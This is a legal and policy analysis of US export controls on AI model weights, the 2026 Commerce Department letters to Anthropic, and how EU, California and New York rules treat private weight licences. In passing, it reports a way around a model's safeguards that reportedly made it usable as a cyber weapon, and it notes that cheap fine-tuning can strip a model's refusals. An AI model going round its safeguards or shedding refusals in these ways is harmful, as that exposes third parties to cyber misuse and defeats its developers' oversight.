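The restrictions varied by country, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Developers couldn't send these weights to countries under US arms embargoes, such as China and Russia. In most other countries, only companies based in the United States or one of 18 close allies could store them, and only in data centres that met strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security, staff and suppliers. A licence exception called AIA let these companies export weights without applying for a licence each time.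 Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* adds that the control also covered some weights produced abroad on chips made with US technology.

The Netherlands was one of the 18 allies, so the Dutch company could probably have kept its copy in Rotterdam. It could have put another copy in Turkey only if the data centre there met the security standards. A Turkish company, or an Emirati one such as G42, would have needed a licence to hold the weights itself.

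The reasoning followed from the US government's restrictions on China's access to the chips that train advanced models. Those restrictions would achieve much less if China could obtain the finished models. The security standards were meant to prevent theft from foreign data centres, which a ban on sales to China wouldn't stop.

BIS exempted open-weight models because nobody can contain a file that is already on the internet. The exemption was realistic, but it limited what the control could achieve, since an adversary could still download the best of those models. Distillation also weakened the threshold, because it can give a smaller model much of a larger one's ability with far fewer operations. In April 2025, seven Republican senators objected to the whole rule, arguing that it burdened American companies and would send their customers to cheap Chinese suppliers.

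### When the rule actually ended

Published accounts differ on whether the rule was in force, because the government stopped applying it long before repealing it. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies didn't have to comply with most of it until 15 May. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The department said in one version of its press release that it had "announced" a rescission and in the other that it had "initiated" one.

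An agency can't repeal a regulation just by announcing the repeal in a press release. On 12 May 2026, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, published a decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), that described the rule as still legally in effect. The Commerce Department had told GAO that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department finished the formal process.

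On 19 November 2026, a new regulation on remote access to chips completed the formal repeal of the Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in the new regulation that it never enforced the old one. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed 4E091, the control-list entry for model weights. The new regulation is an "interim final rule", so it already applies, but BIS may revise it after public comments close on 19 January 2027.

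The weight control was law from January 2025 to November 2026, but the government never enforced it. Harvard Law Review's essay dates the rescission to May 2025, which fits how the government treated the control in practice but not its legal status.

The United States now has no listed export control specifically for model weights. General restrictions still apply, including those on embargoed countries, blacklisted organisations and certain military uses. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did to Anthropic in June.

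### The letters to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the letter's text in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located". The requirement covered deemed exports, and therefore transfers to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

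This was an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public rulemaking. The department had often used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two authorities that Lutnick cited. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A section of the EAR allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second authority does not fit well with a letter that covered every foreign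 person, including citizens of close allies.

The immediate cause was a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon, which hosts Claude and invests in Anthropic, reportedly told the government about it. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method made Fable usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The public evidence doesn't settle who was right. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. He also said the other departments that review licence applications hadn't reviewed the letter and didn't have to.

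The requirement applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't separate them from American users at short notice, so it shut down both models for everyone within hours.

On 26 June, Lutnick partly relaxed the controls. Anthropic could again provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 remained restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing the models, but the letter contained no details.

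Lutnick withdrew the 12 June controls completely on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added safeguards first. The letters no longer require a special licence for either model.

### Is sending a prompt an export?

The most disputed part of the June letter was its application to people who only used the models over the internet. The law firm Wiley describes BIS's earlier position in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In January 2009, BIS advised that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. It also advised that a company could host software on a US server for foreign users without exporting it, as long as the users couldn't download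 the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A third BIS opinion, from 2011, is similar. All three opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown.

A person who sends Fable a prompt receives an answer but no weights or code, so under those opinions Anthropic has exported nothing. The government might reply that people abroad could gradually extract the technology from the answers through distillation. Harvard Law Review's essay counters that an engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the EAR don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

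A better argument for the government is that some of a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology, such as instructions given to a foreign user for building a controlled radar component. The Law Reform Institute, with an expert on arms export rules, put straightforward questions to models from four leading US developers. Every model produced information that would probably fall under those rules for at least one type of defence article, although nobody built the items to check whether the information was correct.

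But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and didn't identify any controlled answers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered a blanket ban defensible only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which was the fact in dispute.

Congress has also acted as if existing law doesn't cover remote access. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to it. This isn't conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency already has. But the bill would have been largely unnecessary if the June letter's reading of the law were obviously correct.

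The November rule also does not call remote access an export. It uses chip licences to restrict the renting of computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries, starting at the equivalent of roughly 760 NVIDIA H100s. BIS thus controls the hardware based on who will use it remotely. Wiley concludes that this narrows the older position but does not entirely overturn it.

### Why a copy is different

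When a developer sends model weights to a Dutch company in Rotterdam, the file leaves the United States and the company receives the technology itself rather than just its outputs. The argument about remote access therefore doesn't apply. The older opinions don't help the developer either, because they depended on users being unable to download anything. Rozenshtein calls the weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls.

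When an American model runs on a partner's cloud, its weights may be stored abroad. AWS offered Fable 5 in Stockholm as well as Virginia when it launched, so there was very probably a copy in Sweden. Some accounts of the June dispute assumed that the weights had stayed in the US. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, wrote that the weights of leading American models never leave US territory. The government would have had a much stronger case for requiring a licence to send another copy to Sweden than for blocking a Swedish customer's prompts.

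Even then, the Commerce Department would have had to show that the authorities cited in the letter covered the shipment. Proving that something is an export doesn't prove that the department may require a licence for it, especially when the destination is an ally and the stated danger is Chinese or Russian military intelligence. The department could argue that spies might steal the Swedish copy, but it would need some evidence of that risk.

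No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that Fable's answers were "informational materials", which a separate sanctions law protects from some government restrictions. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

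The government has kept the option of sending similar letters. S&P Global reported that Kessler warned in July that BIS could restrict the spread of a model if its developer ignored the president's June order on voluntary testing before release.

### China's draft

China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft distinguishes more clearly between transferring a model and providing remote access, because it covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not using one through a website, app or programming interface.

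A Chinese developer would therefore need permission to install a restricted model in Rotterdam, but not to answer the Dutch company's prompts from a server in Shanghai. This is close to the position BIS took before June 2026. The developer would presumably also need permission to run its own online service on rented machines in Rotterdam, because it would be deploying the model overseas, even though its customers never got the weights.

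Like the American rules, the draft exempts technology that is already public. This matters a great deal because many leading Chinese models are open-weight. The draft also offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The list isn't final, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reported that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

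### What to check before shipping a copy

For the Rotterdam delivery, the American developer should first confirm that no letter or new regulation covers the model. It has to check again just before shipping, since a letter can take effect the same day. Such letters are usually private, so a host or licensee may not know about one unless the developer tells them. The licence should let the developer suspend deliveries and key releases without breaching the contract.

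The developer also has to consider whether the weights might reproduce controlled information, such as engineering documents used for fine-tuning. Weapons data can trigger stricter rules administered by the State Department.

It then needs to know who will really receive the copy and why. It has to check the Dutch company and its owners against US government blacklists and ask whether any military or intelligence agency will use the model. Even an innocent mistake can be expensive, because the government can impose civil penalties without proving intent.

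If the copy travels in a server, the chips may need a licence even though the weights don't. The November rule added a licence requirement for five countries, which covers an H200 server sent to Singapore but not one sent to Rotterdam. Exports to companies based in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting conditions. Google's early on-premises customers include three Singapore government agencies, and whether a new server for one of them needs a licence may depend on whether Google or the agency counts as the end user.

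The developer should also list everyone who will be able to read the weights or use the keys, including its own staff and the host's contractors, with each person's citizenship and permanent residence. This is necessary even for a copy that stays in the United States. If an American bank had held Mythos 5 on its own machines in June, the first letter would have made it risky to let a foreign administrator open the files. Universities and defence companies already manage this problem with technology control plans, which combine staff screening, access logs, training and audits.

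Finally, the parties have to agree where the copy may go next. Storing a backup in another country is a re-export, even if nobody switches it on, and a sale of the Dutch company could give control of the weights to an owner the developer hasn't checked. The licence should require the company to ask the developer before either happens. If the weights are on a sealed server, the developer can also withhold the keys until it has checked the new site or owner.

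## Whether AI regulation counts a private licence as release or deployment

Export law depends on where a copy of a model goes and who receives it. The main AI laws depend instead on when the model first becomes available outside the company that trained it, even if it isn't available to the public.

Suppose a large Californian developer licenses a new model to a single customer, a bank in Frankfurt with an office in New York. The bank runs readable weights on its own servers in both cities and fine-tunes them on its loan files. Nobody else can use the model, even through an API. Training took 2 × 10^26 operations, above every computing threshold in the laws discussed here.

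### When the EU's duties begin

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, the organisation that develops the model and places it on the market under its own name. *Article 3*, the European Commission's official page of definitions, defines "placing on the market" as the first "making available" of a model in the Union. Making available means supplying the model for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity, even if the customer pays nothing. Supplying the model to one customer is therefore enough, and a free trial can count.

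*Recital 97*, in the preamble to the European Union's AI Act, gives software libraries, APIs, direct downloads and physical copies as examples of distribution. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a case almost identical to the bank's, in which a model first reaches the Union "by being copied onto a customer's own infrastructure". The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

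The developer therefore becomes a provider when the weights reach Frankfurt. By then it needs technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of its training data and a representative in the EU. It also has to give the bank enough information to build on the model safely. The bank can complain to the Commission's AI Office if the developer breaks these rules.

Models trained with more than 10^25 operations are presumed to pose "systemic risk", so this developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. The Commission expects developers to estimate training compute before the main training run, so a developer that already plans to sell in the EU may have to give notice months before the bank signs a licence.

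These duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the office can now demand documents, test models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, but this delay does not apply to the bank's new model.

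The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions. In serious cases, it can ask the provider to withdraw or recall a model. The bank would have to carry out the recall of any readable copies.

If the developer sends the weights to a bank in New York, and the bank later uses them in a system in Frankfurt, the developer normally still becomes the provider. But if the licence clearly excludes use in the EU, the Commission treats the bank as the provider. A bank that ignored this clause would breach its contract and take on the legal duties of a model developer.

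### What the bank becomes responsible for

The Act's third term, "putting into service", applies to AI systems, not models. It means supplying a system for first use, or starting to use one's own. If the bank builds a loan-assessment tool around the licensed model, that tool is a system, and the bank is both its provider and its deployer, the Act's word for an organisation that uses a system.

The tool may count as high-risk because the Act's high-risk list includes credit assessment. National Law Review reports that a July 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the duties for systems on this list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. If the bank also builds a customer chatbot, it must already tell customers that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

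Fine-tuning could in principle make the bank a provider of the model as well. The Act doesn't specify how much modification this takes, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough indicator is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training.

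The bank's fine-tuning uses far less compute than that. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. If the model has a trillion parameters, fine-tuning it on a billion tokens of loan files takes 6 × 10^21 operations. A third of the original training compute is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, or roughly 11,000 times as much. If the bank doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25, which is still more than 500 times what the bank used.

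Computing power is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changes a model's safety. Qi's team showed that fine-tuning can remove refusals very cheaply. A bank that did this to its copy might significantly change the model's systemic risk without approaching the one-third threshold. The Commission could still call the bank a provider under the guidelines, because the threshold is only an indicator. But the Commission's *General FAQ* treats it more like a firm rule, and the bank would probably cite the FAQ to argue that it isn't a provider.

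Responsibility also depends on who does the fine-tuning. If the developer does it for the bank, the result is still the developer's model. Under the guidelines, control of the weights may be important in deciding who modified a model, for instance when a customer fine-tunes through an API. This would make the bank responsible for changes made on its ordinary servers, but it is unclear who would be responsible on a sealed server, where the customer can only use the developer's tool. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that newer guidance from the AI Office also considers operational control.

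If the bank did become a provider, its documentation would only have to cover its own changes and the data it used for them. Because the original model poses systemic risk, the bank would also have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and secure it.

### The open-source and military exclusions

The Act exempts some open-source developers from documentation duties, but a model released under a private licence can't qualify. The weights must be public, and anyone must be free to use, change and redistribute them without paying. A developer may verify users' identities for safety reasons, but it loses the exemption if it limits use to research or forbids redistribution. Mistral Large 2's research licence wasn't open source by this standard either. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

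The military exclusion is harder to apply to a licence for weights. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", but the exclusion doesn't mention general-purpose models. If a developer supplied a special model only to a defence ministry, the ministry's targeting or translation system would be exempt. On a literal reading, though, the developer would still have to document the model and notify the Commission.

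The developer could reply that the EU AI Act also leaves national security to the member states. Recital 24 bases the exclusion partly on that principle, which applies to a military model as much as to the system around it. The argument is weaker if the developer has already supplied the same model to a bank, because it has then placed the model on the ordinary market.

### California's definition of "deploy"

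California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines deploying as letting a third party use, modify or copy such a model, or combine it with other software. The bank is a third party and will do all of these things, so delivering the model to it is a deployment.

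The developer must therefore publish a transparency report on its website before or at delivery. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. If the developer and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, the developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

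A deal with one customer can force a developer to reveal a model that the public can't use. The developer doesn't have to name the customer, and it can redact trade secrets or details that would weaken its security if it describes what kind of information it removed and why. But competitors would learn that the model exists. If a large developer doesn't publish the required report, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

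The definition has an exception for access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". If the bank spends two months testing the model on old loan files and telling the developer about the model's mistakes, the developer doesn't have to publish a report yet. If the bank then starts using the model for real applications, the primary purpose has changed and the developer needs to publish the report. Calling a long commercial rollout a "pilot" doesn't qualify it for the exception, which depends on the purpose of the access.

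Fine-tuning doesn't normally bring the bank's licence within this exception, because the bank is adapting the model for its own business rather than helping to develop it. Fine-tuning doesn't make the bank a frontier developer either. The law counts the original training together with later fine-tuning when it measures a model, but a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold. The bank used only a tiny fraction of that amount.

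### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended Act as close to California's law in many respects. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two laws require identical transparency reports, due before or at deployment. If the developer delivers the weights after the Act takes effect, it will almost certainly owe a report in New York too.

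Law firms' summaries of the amended act don't reproduce its definition of "deploy", so a developer that relies on California's exception for testing should check whether the New York text has the same one. The two laws differ in geographic reach. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. The model on the bank's Manhattan server would meet that condition even if the parties signed the licence in California and Germany.

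| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Model covered | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations, with a link to New York |
| Public report at deployment | Yes | Yes |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Registration by large developers | No | A disclosure statement every two years |
| Highest penalty for failing to publish a required report | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

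The bank probably has no duties of its own under the New York law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, license or host other developers' models are not frontier developers. Fine-tuning goes slightly beyond use, and Davis Polk notes that computing used to fine-tune an earlier model counts towards the threshold, as in California. It would still be odd to call the bank a developer because of the 2 × 10^26 operations someone else had already used to train the model.

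One New York provision could still affect the bank. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. According to Morrison Foerster, the state can impose a fine of $1,000 a day on "any person" who operates such a model without one. The developer has the duty to file, so the state would presumably fine the developer. But the bank operates the model, and it can easily check the public list of developers that have filed.

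### The June 2026 executive order

The federal government has no equivalent law, but it has a voluntary framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026 in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The framework covers models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified benchmark, so training computation alone doesn't determine whether the bank's model is included. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether it is.

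A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release "to other trusted partners". A private release can therefore start the process, and the government expects to get access before those partners do. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. The developer and the government jointly choose which partners get early access.

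The order doesn't define a trusted partner or distinguish partners that send prompts from those that receive weights. The bank might qualify, because the early access is meant partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, and elsewhere the order gives community banks as an example of critical infrastructure operators. But if it only wants to process loans, the developer could argue that the bank is an ordinary customer rather than a trusted partner. That would be a strange result, since the weights are easier to steal from a bank's servers than through an API.

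The framework might settle this question, but the administration reportedly declined to publish it after completing it in early August, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. But on 26 June, before the framework was ready, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, although it had planned a general launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch. HSF Kramer argues that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky not to take part. The Center for American Progress opposes the administration, but its description of the system as de facto licensing fits what happened to GPT-5.6. A developer with a covered model would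 be wise to contact the government before sending the model to the bank.

### The bank's licence under each set of rules

| Rules | Does the delivery count? | What the developer must do | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with model duties enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, as placing on the market | Notify the Commission before delivery; have its documents ready by delivery; manage risks afterwards | Follow the rules for any system it builds; take on model duties only after an extremely large modification |
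| California's SB 53, in force | Yes, unless mainly for development or evaluation | Publish a transparency report by delivery | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Almost certainly | Publish a similar report and file a disclosure statement | Probably nothing |
| US executive order, with an unpublished framework | If the model is covered and the bank is a trusted partner | Offer the government up to 30 days' access first, in theory voluntarily | Nothing |

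### Copies that the rules miss

The results would be different if the model were already available through an API. In the EU, a model is placed on the market only when it is first made available, and it remains the same model throughout its lifecycle. California requires the report for a new or substantially modified model. A developer could sell API access in January and give readable weights to 20 banks in June without having to produce a new report, even though the risk of theft would have risen sharply. However, the Commission expects developers of systemic-risk models to reassess risks before key decisions, and sending out readable copies should count as one.

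Security duties also weaken once the copy leaves the developer. Large developers in California must publish how they protect "unreleased model weights" from theft and tampering, but the law doesn't define "unreleased". The transparency report due at deployment must include a release date, which suggests that a deployed model counts as released. On that reading, the developer needn't describe how anyone protects the bank's copy, even though the weights are still secret. New York has the same requirement.

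The EU's security duty lasts for the model's whole life, including its use, so it probably covers the bank's copy. But the duty falls on the developer, which doesn't run the bank's servers and can improve their security only through the contract.

If thieves copied the weights from Frankfurt, the developer would probably have to report it to the AI Office, which counts such a theft as a serious incident. In California, a theft is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. In both places the developer depends on the bank to tell it what happened. New York's governor recognised a similar problem in a memo on signing the original act. The memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), says that a developer reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated company has modified may explain the limits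 of its knowledge.

California's definition of deployment requires a third party but does not define the term, so it is unclear whether giving weights to an affiliate counts. If the developer owned the bank, it could argue that giving the bank the weights was internal use, not deployment. If that argument succeeded, the developer would not need a transparency report, though a large developer would still have to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and regularly send the state a summary.

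That argument is weaker under the EU's rules. A model that a company uses internally can count as placed on the market if the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights, as loan decisions do. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, argues that leading developers' internal models usually fall under the Act once they are part of a working system. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising systems when related companies make the model and the system.

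The public may never get a useful report on a classified version. Delivery to the Pentagon instead of a bank would still be a deployment under California's law. But the developer could redact details for national security, and the law doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. A developer might also decide that a version with fewer refusals, such as Claude Gov, isn't "substantially modified" and needs no report of its own, and large developers write their own criteria for that decision.

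### Should a transfer of custody be its own category?

None of these rules treats handing over a copy as a separate event with its own duties. A legislature could create such a category for transfers in which the recipient can read the weights. The developer might have to notify a regulator confidentially before each transfer, and the recipient might have to meet a security standard, report thefts and prove when the licence ends that it has deleted its copies.

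The main argument for a separate category for private licences is that the risk depends on who holds the weights, while the present duties depend on when the model first became available. The twentieth customer, say a bank with poor security, can pose more risk than the first. A separate category would also put duties on the recipient, which controls the building, staff and logs. For a private licence, a confidential notice to the regulator would work better than a public web page, because the regulator needs to know where copies are and the public mostly doesn't.

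Contracts may not be enough to protect the weights, because the developer and the bank don't bear all the harm from a theft. If criminals used a stolen model to attack hospitals, most of the harm would fall on people who had no part in the licence, so the developer and the bank would tend to spend less on security than the public would want. The security standards in the abandoned US export rule of 2025 addressed this problem for copies abroad, but not for copies in the United States.

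Lawmakers have begun to distinguish between developers by how much control they keep. In a recital on AI-generated sexual images, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the AI Omnibus, mentions further measures against misuse for providers that keep "effective control" of a system, for instance through a web interface. It also treats how a provider distributes its system as a factor in which corrections are reasonable. A custody category would extend that idea from the developer's duties to the recipient's.

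One objection is that custody is hard to define. The owner of a sealed server has the hardware but isn't supposed to be able to read the weights. A cloud company may create and delete copies every day as demand changes, and a notice for each one would be useless. Lawmakers could instead regulate each organisation that can read the weights and let it report its sites together. They would still have to decide whether to include the owner of a sealed server, who might break the protection.

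Another objection is that regulation could push customers towards open-weight models, which anyone can copy without notifying a regulator. A bank might choose a slightly weaker public model to avoid inspections, and the developer would lose a sale with no gain in safety. The duties could instead apply only to models with dangerous abilities that no open-weight model matches, and end when one does. That would require regular testing, but it would exempt most commercial licences.

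Some banks will reply that they already follow strict cybersecurity rules. In the EU, for example, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required them to manage technology risks and report major incidents since January 2025. These rules should help protect model weights, but they are meant to keep financial services running and protect customers' data, and a thief could copy a model without interrupting payments. Adding a few requirements to banks' existing inspections might therefore work better than creating a new regulator, but licensees in less regulated industries may have no such inspections.

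A register of copies would also be valuable to spies. The regulator could reduce that risk by recording only the licensee, the number of copies and the security standard, while the licensee kept a record of the exact locations for inspectors to check on site. Even so, the case for a separate category is much stronger if it covers only readable copies of the most dangerous models, rather than every private licence. There are few such copies, so the paperwork would be manageable, and the theft of even one could do great harm.
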